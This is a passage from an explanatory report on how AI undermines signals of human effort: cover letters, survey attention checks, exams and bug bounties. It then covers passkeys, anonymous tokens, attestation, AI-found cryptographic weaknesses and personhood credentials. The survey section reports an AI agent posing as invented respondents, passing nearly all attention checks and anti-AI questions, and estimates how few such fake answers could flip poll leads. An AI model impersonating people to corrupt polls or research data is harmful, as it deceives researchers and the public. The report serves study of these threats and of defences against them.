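Freelancers who did not use the tool lost credit too, because clients could not tell who had used it. Some of them may have used ChatGPT instead, so the 36% may overstate the loss to those who wrote their own letters.

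Able freelancers probably lose the most. Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market with proposals that carried no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of freelancers won 19% fewer jobs, and the least able fifth won 14% more. Able freelancers in this market tend to have higher costs, so they lose work when clients choose mainly on price. Average pay fell 5%, so clients were about as well off even though they hired weaker freelancers.

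These losses are simulated, and the real ones are probably smaller, because the value of a good proposal fell by about two fifths, not to zero. Cui and colleagues found no change in hiring, completed jobs or pay in the five months after the launch. Clients seem to have relied on work histories instead of proposals. But both studies describe one website, where past clients' reviews are unusually easy to find, and a school leaver applying for a first job has no such record.

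Outside that website, better letters may not help applicants. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not get them more interviews, because it mostly improved standard passages that matter little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued good human-written letters more.

### An AI agent that answers surveys

Online survey companies pay people small sums to answer questions, and some respondents click through without reading. Researchers catch them with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer or a question about a paragraph the respondent has just seen. A person who passes has made some effort. But the checks were designed to catch bored people and crude scripts, and a capable language model can pass them because it processes all the text.

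In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested survey attention checks with an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini. In each survey, the agent played an invented person with a set age, income, education and state of residence, and kept its answers consistent with earlier ones. Westwood gave it 20 attention checks from published research, 300 times each. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%.

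Questions designed to catch AI did little better. One told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. Some researchers set tasks that are easy for a model and hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent declined 97.7% of them. It was less convincing on general knowledge, naming 75% of US state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for typical respondents.

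Westwood also calculated how many false responses from such agents would have changed which candidate led in election polls. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had about 1,600 respondents on average, between 10 and 52 would have been enough. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 false answers for the other candidate reverse it.

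The number is small because the race was close. With 1,600 honest respondents, chance alone can move the gap between two candidates by almost five points, so a careful reader would not have trusted a one-point lead anyway. But averaging many polls tends to cancel out chance errors, not false answers that all favour one side. In Westwood's simulation of ten polls, an attacker who got fewer than 30 false responses into each of five polls could turn a narrow lead into a statistical tie.

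Such an attacker would also need accounts with the survey company, and the company would have to select them for the poll. Westwood thinks polls that recruit people by postal address are probably immune, and that surveys anyone can join are the most exposed. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an open questionnaire on foot care that its organisers promoted through clinical networks and social media in September 2025. They expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

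### How many respondents are AI agents?

Companies that run standing survey panels say Westwood tested the wrong thing. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish an agent that completes one survey from one that joins a panel, builds up a believable history and stays undetected across many surveys. Westwood demonstrated only the first. They also object that Westwood withheld the agent's code, so nobody else can check the results. One of the five authors works for Prolific, a large panel company, and another used to advise it. Prolific made a similar case in Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, which says the agent had passed "the easy tests".

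*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study that Prolific then funded and its employee Andrew Gordon led, recruited 5,200 people from ten platforms. An automated check flagged 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and 1% or less everywhere else. Most of the flagged responses were so poor that they looked like the work of older scripts. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the check made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by agents and 124 completed by people. Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, pointed out that outsiders cannot test the check because Prolific has not released it.

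The best independent measurement came in October 2026. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on 211 people in person and on several commercial agents. They kept the five that nearly all the people passed and many of the agents failed, then ran the survey on seven platforms:

| Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
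|---|---|
| People in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

With about 200 respondents, Prolific's rate was not reliably different from that of in-person respondents. Mechanical Turk's rate was clearly different, and this distorted the findings. Mechanical Turk respondents rated using AI on surveys as much more ethical than in-person respondents did, but the difference was no longer significant once Zhang and colleagues removed everyone who had failed a test.

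These rates are several times higher than Prolific's, most likely because the two studies counted different things. The most effective test used by Zhang and colleagues looked at how respondents typed, so it could also catch a person pasting in text from a chatbot. Prolific's check looked for automated software. If that explanation is right, most of the gap consists of real people who handed over part of the work. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* provides other evidence of such people. It describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. These respondents are human, but they are still a problem for a researcher who wants people's own words.

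Smaller checks also suggest that agents are uncommon on ordinary panels. In *Searching for survey bots*, Gasior (2026) gave 200 US respondents puzzles that most people get right and models often get wrong, such as an altered version of a famous optical illusion. Between 4% and 8% failed often enough to look suspicious, and Gasior estimated that no more than 2–3% were possible bots. Gasior works for Conjointly, the survey company whose suppliers provided the sample. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, researchers who had suspected bots in their own Prolific data accepted that their evidence was insufficient.

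People also committed most of the earlier fraud. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes the researcher Leib Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people abroad who knew little English and took surveys for the money.

Zhang and colleagues' last experiment suggests why agents are still rare and who might use them. Independent experts built six agents without knowing the tests, and the tests caught all six. A seventh expert, who knew the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that passed all four it attempted. Per survey, it took 22.5 minutes, against 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1, so nobody would run it for the money. But someone who wanted to change a poll could get 52 responses for about $324. Getting 52 accounts onto a well-run panel would be much harder than paying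 for the responses, so a poll's protection depends mainly on how the company admits its respondents. In Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), Westwood similarly says that the technology to verify real people already exists and pollsters need the will to use it.

### Exam answers under invented names

Universities have a similar problem with unsupervised student work. In 2024 Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading published a test of their own university's marking. They submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4 to unsupervised online exams in five undergraduate psychology modules, under the names of 33 invented students. The markers did not know about the experiment.

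The markers raised no concern about 94% of the AI submissions, which is the exam's false accept rate as a check that students did their own work. With so few submissions, the true rate could be as low as about 80%. On average, the AI answers scored about half a grade boundary higher than the students' answers. They scored lower only in the final-year module, which the researchers attributed to its demand for more abstract reasoning.

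That last advantage has probably disappeared. In early 2023, University of Minnesota law professors blind-marked ChatGPT's answers to four exams and gave it a C+ on average. In 2025, University of Maryland professors marked answers by OpenAI's o3 to eight law exams on the same curve as their students' work, and the grades ranged from B to A+. The exams were different, and the Maryland professors were measuring quality rather than trying to detect cheating. But o3 is now an old model, and a marker has little reason to doubt an answer that would earn a good student an A. Software detectors do better than the Reading markers did, except on text reworded to avoid detection.

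### A flood of bug reports

When writing takes little effort, readers have to do more work to sort good submissions from bad ones. From 2019, the maintainers of curl, a free program that moves data for billions of devices, paid rewards to people who reported security flaws. According to Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, fewer than 5% of reports in 2025 described a real flaw, down from more than 15% in earlier years.

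Three or four volunteers each spent half an hour or more on every report. At the low end, that is 1.5 hours per report, so the reading needed to find one real flaw rose from about 10 hours to at least 30. In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of reports were obvious AI output. Removing those would have raised a 5% success rate only to about 6%, so they do not fully explain the change. Either many AI-written reports were harder to recognise, or people were also sending worse ones.

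AI can be good at finding bugs. In September 2025, curl's developers fixed dozens that a researcher had found with AI tools. The worthless reports came from people who had not checked the AI's output. Skipping that check used to be difficult, because writing a convincing report required understanding the code. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

Clients on Freelancer.com coped with a similar flood by seriously considering a smaller share of applications. Galdin and Silbert found that applications per job rose from 29 to 63 after ChatGPT's release, while the number clients seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17. The writing tool may not be the main cause of the rise, since Cui and colleagues saw no large increase after its launch. They suggest that the site's limits on monthly applications held the numbers down.

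### Were these signals worth keeping?

Written work was never a very reliable test of effort, which is one reason not to regret losing it. Students could buy essays long before AI could write them. A 2018 review by Philip Newton found that, in surveys conducted since 2014, an average of 15.7% of students admitted paying someone to do their work. Applicants with educated parents or money for a tutor had help that others lacked, and a fluent letter may reflect an applicant's first language more than their skill as a programmer.

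An experiment provides good evidence that help with writing can get able people hired. Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton studied nearly half a million job seekers on an online platform and gave a randomly chosen group software that corrected errors in their résumés. Those who got it were 8% more likely to find work, and their employers were no less satisfied with them. Employers had apparently been passing over good workers because of such errors.

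However, a tool that corrects the grammar in a letter removes different information from one that writes the whole letter. Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, clients paid no detectable premium for general qualities such as clear English and a professional tone, but did pay for evidence that the freelancer had read and understood the job. A tool that fixes spelling preserves that evidence, while one that reads the advertisement for the freelancer removes it. Similarly, in a history exam, a student with dyslexia loses marks for spelling, which the examiner does not mean to test, so help with spelling makes the mark more accurate. If the model also supplies the argument, the mark measures the model's work instead of the student's.

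Employers who give up on letters may also turn to less fair ways of judging applicants. Clients on Freelancer.com moved towards reputation scores, which favour people who already have work. Before ChatGPT, 71% of the freelancers applying for the jobs in Galdin and Silbert's data had never been hired on the site. For them, a good proposal was one of the few ways to stand out without offering a lower price. Visible characteristics such as reputation explained only about 3% of the estimated differences in ability, so they were a poor substitute for proposals.

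## Keys and tokens held on a device

A check based on a cryptographic key depends on what the visitor holds rather than on a skill that AI can imitate, such as solving a puzzle, speaking or writing a cover letter. The site requires proof that a device contains a particular secret number, and even the most capable model is no better than a person at guessing a random 256-bit number. To get in, an attacker has to steal the key, trick its owner into using it, buy a device that already has one, or break the cryptography.

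Websites use device keys in two main ways. Passkeys let a site recognise a returning customer. Anonymous tokens let a site accept a stranger because a company the site trusts has vouched for the stranger's device. The site does not learn whose device it is.

### Logging in with a passkey

A passkey is a pair of keys that a phone, computer or USB security key creates for one account on one website. The device keeps the secret key and the site stores the public one. When the customer returns to bank.example, the login runs like this:

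1. The bank's server sends the browser a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
2. The browser writes the challenge into a short record, together with the address of the page that asked. The page cannot alter that address.
3. The device looks for a passkey made for that address. If it has one, it asks the owner for a touch, a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. The comparison happens on the device, so the bank never receives the face or fingerprint.
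4. The device signs the record with the secret key.
5. The server checks the signature with the public key it stored, and checks that the challenge and the address are the right ones.

In symbols, the device computes

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}\big(a \,\|\, H(c)\big)$$

Here *sk* is the secret key, *c* is the browser's record, and *H* is a function that condenses the record into a short value called a hash. The device adds its own data, *a*, which contains two flags and a hash of the site's address. One flag shows whether somebody touched the device, and the other shows whether the device checked their face, fingerprint or PIN.

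Signing the address defeats most phishing. A customer who lands on a fake page at bank-example.com has no passkey for that address, so the device has nothing to sign with. A fraudster can relay a six-digit code to the real bank seconds after a customer types it into the fake page, but with a passkey there is no signature to relay. Recording a genuine login does not help the fraudster either, because the next challenge will be different. The FIDO Alliance lists real-time phishing and repeated approval requests among the attacks that banks now face, and passkeys protect well against both.

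A passkey login proves that whoever is logging in controls the registered key, but not who they are, so a bank still needs an identity check when a customer opens an account. Apple and Google also copy passkeys between a person's devices through their online accounts, and a thief who takes over such an account may get the passkeys too. After login, the site recognises the browser by a cookie, so someone who steals the cookie doesn't need the passkey.

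The login also doesn't prove that a human is present. The device's own software sets the touch flag, and a program that stores passkeys can set it when nobody is there. One party can also create 1,000 passkeys for 1,000 accounts at almost no cost, so passkeys do nothing against a Sybil attack. A customer who believes a fraudster's story will approve the payment with a genuine passkey. Fideuram's chairman, for example, gave the payment orders himself and would have passed this check.

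### Vouching for a stranger's device

A site that wants to know whether a new visitor is a person has no stored key to compare with. Privacy Pass, an internet standard, lets it rely on someone else's judgment. Apple has built a version of it into iPhones, iPads and Macs since 2022 under the name Private Access Tokens, which can spare their owners a CAPTCHA. When an iPhone opens a sign-up page that uses them:

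1. The site sends a challenge that names an issuer it trusts. Cloudflare and Fastly, a company with a similar network, were the first issuers.
2. The phone makes up a random token number and disguises it, a step called blinding.
3. The phone sends the disguised number to Apple, the attester. Apple checks that the request comes from a genuine device with an Apple account in good standing, and that this device has not been asking for unusually many tokens.
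4. Apple passes the disguised number to the issuer, which signs it without knowing what it is.
5. The phone removes the disguise and gives the site the signed token, which the site checks with the issuer's public key.

Apple knows which device requested a token but not which site the token is for. The issuer communicates with Apple and never with the phone, and the site learns only that the token is valid. The standard, *Privacy Pass Issuance* (Celi et al., 2024), states that a token proves only that a given server created it in the past.

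### Signing a number without seeing it

The cryptographer David Chaum invented blind signatures in the early 1980s for untraceable digital cash, according to the specification *RSA Blind Signatures*. In RSA, one of the oldest kinds of digital signature, the issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power *d*, then to the power *e*, and taking the remainder after dividing by *N* gives the original number back.

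Take *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. The phone has token number 5 and picks 2 as its random blinding factor.

| Step | Who does it | Calculation | Remainder after dividing by 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Phone | 5 × 2³ = 40 | 7 |
| Sign | Issuer | 7⁷ = 823,543 | 28 |
| Unblind | Phone | 28 ÷ 2 | 14 |
| Check | Site | 14³ = 2,744 | 5 |

The issuer sees 7 and returns 28. The site sees 5 and 14, and accepts the token because 14³ leaves the remainder 5. For a token number *m* and blinding factor *r*, the method works because

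$$(m\,r^{e})^{d} = m^{d}\,r^{ed} \equiv m^{d}\,r \pmod N$$

so dividing by *r* leaves *m*<sup>*d*</sup>, which is exactly the signature the issuer would have made on *m* itself.

Suppose the issuer records every number it signs and later obtains the site's records too. It finds the token 5 and tries to work out whether that token came from the request it logged as 7. A phone with token number 5 and blinding factor 2 would have sent 7, but so would a phone with token number 2 and blinding factor 26, because 2 × 26³ leaves the same remainder as 5 × 2³. Each of the 20 usable token numbers has exactly one blinding factor that turns it into 7. Since phones choose the factor at random, the logged 7 fits every token equally well, and the issuer can't narrow it down however much computing power it has.

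Real tokens use an *N* of 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. They also scramble the token number before signing it, because in the toy version anyone could multiply two valid signatures to get a third.

The mathematics hides the link between the request and the token, but other clues can reveal it. If only one phone requested a token at 3:02 and a site received one a second later, the two are easy to match. An issuer could also sign one person's tokens with a unique key, so phones need a way to confirm that everyone gets the same key. Extra information on the token can also narrow down who requested it. *Partially Blind RSA Signatures* (2025) adds a visible label, which could hold an expiry date. If a million tokens a day were divided evenly among 200 labels, each token would be one of 5,000 with the same label instead of one of a million.

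### Real phones without people

Attestation gives evidence about a device. The maker puts a secret key in a chip at the factory, and the chip uses it to sign statements such as "this is an unmodified phone of this model". The statement can be true even if nobody is holding the phone.

Fraudsters already run racks of real phones, and the economics favour them unless the attester strictly limits each device. Suppose a used phone costs $100, lasts a year and gets 100 tokens a day. Each token then costs about a quarter of a cent, compared with about two cents for a hired CAPTCHA solver. Raising the cost above two cents would mean allowing at most 13 tokens a day, which might inconvenience people who visit many websites. Protecting the account that sells for $5 in earlier examples would mean limiting each phone to fewer than 20 accounts in its lifetime. That limit seems feasible, since few people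 open 20 accounts with one provider, but someone has to count the accounts per device, and anonymous tokens make that harder by design.

Copying the key out of the chip is less attractive to most attackers. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) estimates that extracting a key from a TPM, the security chip in most PCs, costs at most tens of thousands of dollars, and $20,000 would instead buy 200 used phones.

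An AI agent on its owner's phone passes the check without fraud. Apple examines the hardware and the account, which are the same whether the owner or an assistant fills in a form on a genuine iPhone. A shop may be happy with that result because the order comes from a customer, but a pollster would not be.

Some real people cannot pass these checks. On recent Android versions, Google's Play Integrity, which apps use to check phones, gives its strongest verdict only to devices with a security update from the past year, so owners lose it after the manufacturer stops issuing updates. GrapheneOS, a version of Android built for privacy and security, fails the stronger checks because Google has not certified it. People who run Linux on a laptop usually have no attester. Many of these people already score badly on invisible bot checks, and they will be at a further disadvantage if sites treat a missing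 token as suspicious.

### Who gets to be the attester

In July 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would bring attestation to the whole web. A page would request a signed statement that the browser was running in a trustworthy environment. The browser would get this statement from an attester, such as Google's own Play service on Android. The engineers wanted to help sites detect bots, fake advertising views and cheating in games.

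Critics, including Mozilla and the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers, objected that Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal would let sites turn away any browser or operating system that the attester did not approve. Google would have been a leading attester while also being the dominant browser maker and the largest seller of the advertising that some browsers block.

The engineers had considered a safeguard in which browsers would withhold the statement from a small random share of visits. If Chrome withheld it 5% of the time, a site that required it would turn away 5% of genuine Chrome visits, which most sites would not accept. But the safeguard also undermines the check, because a site that has to admit visitors without a statement will also admit a bot that doesn't send one.

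Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and said it would test a narrower version for web content inside Android apps. Apple had released its tokens a year earlier to much less protest, partly because a Private Access Token does not describe the device, and partly because Safari has far fewer users than Chrome, so few sites could require Apple's token without losing too many visitors. Pressure to try again has grown, and in 2026 Ousat and colleagues recommended that bot checks rely on attestation, which raises the same question that led Google to drop its proposal.

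### Whether AI weakens the mathematics

Everything above assumes that nobody can work out a secret key from its public key. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break RSA and other current signatures. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) lists Leiden researchers among HAWK's designers.

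HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's underlying structure that nobody had exploited. This took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would have needed keys twice as long to be as strong as their designers had intended. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. No product had used it, so public review worked as intended, only much faster than usual.

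The September result concerned RSA, which tokens do use. An RSA key is safe as long as nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product is *N*. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two factors of an 896-bit challenge number, found with Claude on 19 September. Anyone can check them by multiplying. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Claude's contribution was engineering work. Weis used it to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips (GPUs), and the run took ten days and used about 30 GPU-years.

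The best published method for factoring a large *N* takes time roughly proportional to

$$\exp\left(1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) uses this formula to calculate that a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896 and would take about a trillion GPU-years. By the same formula, a 1,024-bit key is only about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896, so a large organisation could plausibly break one. Google DeepMind's agents have since found two ways to make attacks on 1,024-bit keys cheaper, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Privacy Pass tokens use 2,048-bit keys, which remain secure despite these results.

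### The December warnings

On 2 December the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods that should resist quantum computers. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. Three days later, in a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected systems and are keeping their methods secret.

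Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who co-wrote the 2018 paper that introduced Privacy Pass, noticed that the NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA. He concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that those curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Most passkeys use one of them, P-256.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA already preferred larger curves and RSA in its earlier guidance, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. But browser makers' behaviour since then supports Valsorda's view. Garrett points out that Chrome will stop trusting P-256 for intermediate certificates, which are used to sign websites' certificates, but still accept 2,048-bit RSA. Experts had rated P-256 as the stronger of the two.

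Whether RSA is also affected matters a great deal for tokens, but the evidence conflicts. The NSA still tolerates 2,048-bit RSA for older systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a private briefing. He told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs replacing. That could be a judgment about RSA or just advice to replace everything at once.

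| Use | Kind of key | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most passkeys, many device chips | P-256 | Probably weaker than its rating, by an unpublished amount |
| Tokens that any site can check, including Apple's | 2,048-bit RSA | No published attack comes close |
| Tokens that only the issuer's key can check | P-384 | The NSA accepts it as a stopgap |
| Post-quantum signatures | ML-DSA | Unaffected, according to Anthropic and OpenAI |

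A weakness in P-256 would not expose every account at once. To forge a passkey login, an attacker needs the customer's public key, which normally only the site stores, and may have to pay for a separate calculation for each customer. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) notes that no public paper estimates the cost of an attack. If an attack costs more than the tens of thousands of dollars that Garrett estimates for extracting a key from a chip, a weak key in hardware is still safer than a strong one in an ordinary file. A device maker's signing key is a much more attractive target, because an attacker who broke it could vouch for any number of nonexistent phones.

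An attacker who broke an issuer's key could forge tokens until the issuer changed the key. Blinding would prevent the attacker from using it to trace old tokens.

### Replacing the keys

Defenders can fix weak cryptography more easily than a weak CAPTCHA. A harder puzzle takes honest visitors more time, whereas moving from 2,048-bit to 3,072-bit RSA makes an attack about 65,000 times as hard by NIST's ratings and adds a few milliseconds to each signature. Switching to a different kind of mathematics takes defenders more work, but visitors hardly notice the change.

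NIST had planned to discourage the current methods from 2030 and forbid them from 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. The main replacement for signatures, ML-DSA, relies on structured lattices, a type of mathematical grid. AI has also found a new quantum attack on problems of this kind, which Anthropic shared in November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a panel of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations against the smallest version of ML-DSA, making it much less efficient than older attacks. The panel expects the attack to improve, and recommends continuing the move while standardising alternatives based on other mathematics.

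Passkeys can switch to post-quantum signatures fairly directly, by creating a new key pair at the next login, but an ML-DSA signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. Tokens are harder to switch because blind RSA relies on a property that ML-DSA lacks, which is that multiplying a number before signing multiplies the signature in a predictable way. Neither of the two kinds of token defined in Celi and colleagues' standard is post-quantum. Researchers have designed blind signatures that should resist quantum computers, but they are larger and the web has no agreed standard for them.

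Hardware will probably be the slowest part to change. Garrett says that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256, and some USB security keys do not allow software updates. Once sites stop accepting the old keys, the owners of those devices will have to buy new ones or log in some other way.

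## Credentials that prove a unique person or a single fact

A device attestation shows that a phone is genuine, but one person can own several phones. A site that wants to limit each person to one account has to rely on someone who checks for duplicate people, as issuers of personhood credentials do. Adler and colleagues define a personhood credential as a certificate that the issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer.

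The issuer, which could be a government, a company or a charity, enrols each person once. The holder keeps the credential on a phone. A service, such as a forum or a ticket shop, asks the holder for proof and never needs to contact the issuer.

Adler and colleagues set two requirements:

- **A credential limit.** An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and uses expiry dates or repeat checks to limit theft and transfer.
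- **Unlinkable pseudonyms.** The holder appears at each service under a pseudonym used only there. The services and the issuer cannot connect one pseudonym with another, or with a name, even if they pool their records.

To enforce a limit, a service has to recognise returning visitors, which usually means it can also track them. A short calculation lets it enforce the limit without being able to track them.

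### One secret and many pseudonyms

At enrolment, the holder's phone makes up a long random secret *s* and sends the issuer its hash, *H*(*s*), from which nobody can work back to *s*. The issuer checks that the applicant is new and adds *H*(*s*) to a public list *L*. When the holder later signs up at service *v*, the phone computes

$$n = H(s, v)$$

and sends *n* to the service. With it goes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is "I know a secret *s* whose hash is on the list *L*, and I computed *n* from that *s* and the name of this service."

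The same person always gets the same *n* at the same site, so the site can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. Another site has a different *v*, so the person gets a different *n* there. One secret might give 7f3a… at a forum and c914… at a ticket shop, and nobody without the secret can link the two. Cryptographers call *n* a nullifier. The idea comes from digital cash, where a similar number stops people from spending a coin twice.

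| Party | What it learns at enrolment | What it learns when the holder signs up somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The applicant's evidence, and *H*(*s*) | Nothing |
| Service | Nothing | *n*, and that it came from a secret on the list |
| Issuer and services together | The same as the issuer | Still no link between *n* and a person |

The secret has to be random, because if phones used passport numbers, anyone with a list of those numbers could compute every holder's pseudonym at any site. The mathematics protects only the credential, so two services can still match a customer by email address or browser, and timing can reveal who people are, as it can with anonymous tokens.

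Lost phones are a harder problem because an issuer that kept no link between people and credentials can't tell which one to cancel. If it issues another, the holder gets a new secret and so a new pseudonym on every site, which means a banned user could return by reporting a lost phone. Expiry dates have the same side effect if each renewal brings a new secret. Monthly renewal would then allow twelve accounts a year at a site that meant to allow one. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes or an encrypted record for recovery, and accept that some issuers may prefer an imperfect process that protects privacy better. World, the company behind the largest such system, has added account recovery and replaceable keys to its credential, according to SecurityBrief.

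### Proving membership without saying who

In 1989, Claus Schnorr published a method for proving that you know a secret without revealing it. In a small example, the holder's secret is 7, and the public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23. Everyone knows the public key, and the list contains keys like this one instead of hashes.

| Step | Who does it | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
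| Commit | Holder, with a random 5 | 2⁵ = 32, divided by 23 | Remainder 9 |
| Challenge | Service | Picks a number at random | 3 |
| Respond | Holder | 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, divided by 11 | Remainder 4 |
| Check | Service | 2⁴ = 16, and 9 × 13³ = 19,773, divided by 23 | Both leave 16 |

The holder divides by 11 because the powers of 2 start to repeat after eleven steps. Anyone who can answer two challenges after the same commitment can calculate the secret, 7, from the answers. A cheat who does not know the secret can therefore prepare an answer to only one challenge in advance, so the cheat succeeds one time in 11 here, and practically never with numbers of realistic size.

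The service learns nothing about the secret from the exchange because anyone could make up the same record without knowing the secret. The service itself could pick the challenge 3 and the response 4, then work backwards to the only commitment that passes, which is 9.

The same trick hides which key belongs to the holder. Suppose the list contains the keys 13 and 8, and the holder knows only the secret behind 13. The holder invents an exchange for key 8 in advance, using a challenge of 6. The two challenges must add up to the number the service sends, so when the service sends 9, the holder has to answer a challenge of 3 honestly for key 13. Both exchanges check out, and the service cannot tell which one is invented.

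With millions of keys this proof would be enormous, so working systems arrange the list as a tree of hashes and use more compact proofs. Many of these compact proofs depend on a different type of elliptic curve from P-256, and nobody has said publicly whether the weaknesses announced in December affect those curves. If they do, an attacker might be able to forge proofs of enrolment. Old pseudonyms would stay private, because their privacy depends only on the hash.

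### Enrolling each person once

The proof shows that a secret is on the list, but it cannot show that the issuer put each person there only once. Issuers have four main ways of trying:

| Method | What limits duplicates | Who has trouble enrolling | Cost to the person | Scale so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | One document number, one credential | People without documents | Low, for those who have them | Potentially billions |
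| Iris scans | Comparison with everyone already enrolled | People far from a scanner or unwilling to use one | A trip and a scan | About 18 million (World) |
| Social vouching | Members vouch for people they know | People who know no members | Time, sometimes a deposit | Thousands |
| In-person events | Nobody can be in two places at once | People who can't attend | Repeated attendance | Small trials |

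**Documents** are the cheapest starting point. Adler and colleagues explain that an issuer can record that someone has used a particular passport without recording which credential it gave them. But dual nationals can have two passports, and a renewed passport usually has a new number, so an issuer needs a way to catch these cases. About 850 million people have no official identity document.

**Biometric enrolment** has to answer a harder question than a face match at a bank. The bank compares the applicant with one portrait, whereas an issuer compares each newcomer with everybody on its list. If two different people match by mistake with probability *f*, and *N* people have already enrolled, then

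$$\Pr(\text{a new person looks like a duplicate}) = 1-(1-f)^N \approx N f \quad \text{when } Nf \text{ is small}$$

NIST allows face-matching systems a false match rate of up to one in 10,000. At that rate, a newcomer checked against a list of 18 million people would falsely match about 1,800 of them. To wrongly reject fewer than 1% of newcomers, the system would need a false match rate below about one in 1.8 billion.

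India's identity scheme, Aadhaar, shows that biometrics can detect most duplicate enrolments among tens of millions of people. It records each person's ten fingerprints and both irises. By its operator's own figures, in 2012, with 84 million people enrolled, the system wrongly flagged 0.057% of newcomers as duplicates and missed 0.035% of real duplicates. The first rate works out to about one false match in 150 billion comparisons. False matches become more common as the list grows, and they affect the same people on every attempt because irises don't change.

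**Social vouching** avoids documents and scans. BrightID analyses who is connected to whom, and Proof of Humanity asks existing members to vouch for a newcomer's video. Adler and colleagues doubt that such systems can establish uniqueness, since someone with several separate social circles may get a credential through each. Douceur's objection that false members can vouch for each other applies here too. Membership has stayed small, and Proof of Humanity had roughly 17,000 people in 2022. Its videos show members' faces publicly, which gives up much of the privacy a personhood credential is supposed to provide.

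**In-person events** meet Douceur's condition that the tester examine everyone at the same moment. In the "pseudonym parties" that Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed in 2008, people gather at announced places at the same hour, the organisers close the doors, and everyone gets one credential on the way out. Attendees don't have to show a document, but they have to keep coming back, which is difficult for carers, shift workers and many disabled people. A dishonest organiser could also hand out extra credentials.

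### World's numbers, partners and regulators

World ID is the largest system built for this purpose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the project, which began as Worldcoin. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes its Orb, a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human. Many people have received World's cryptocurrency, WLD, in return for a scan.

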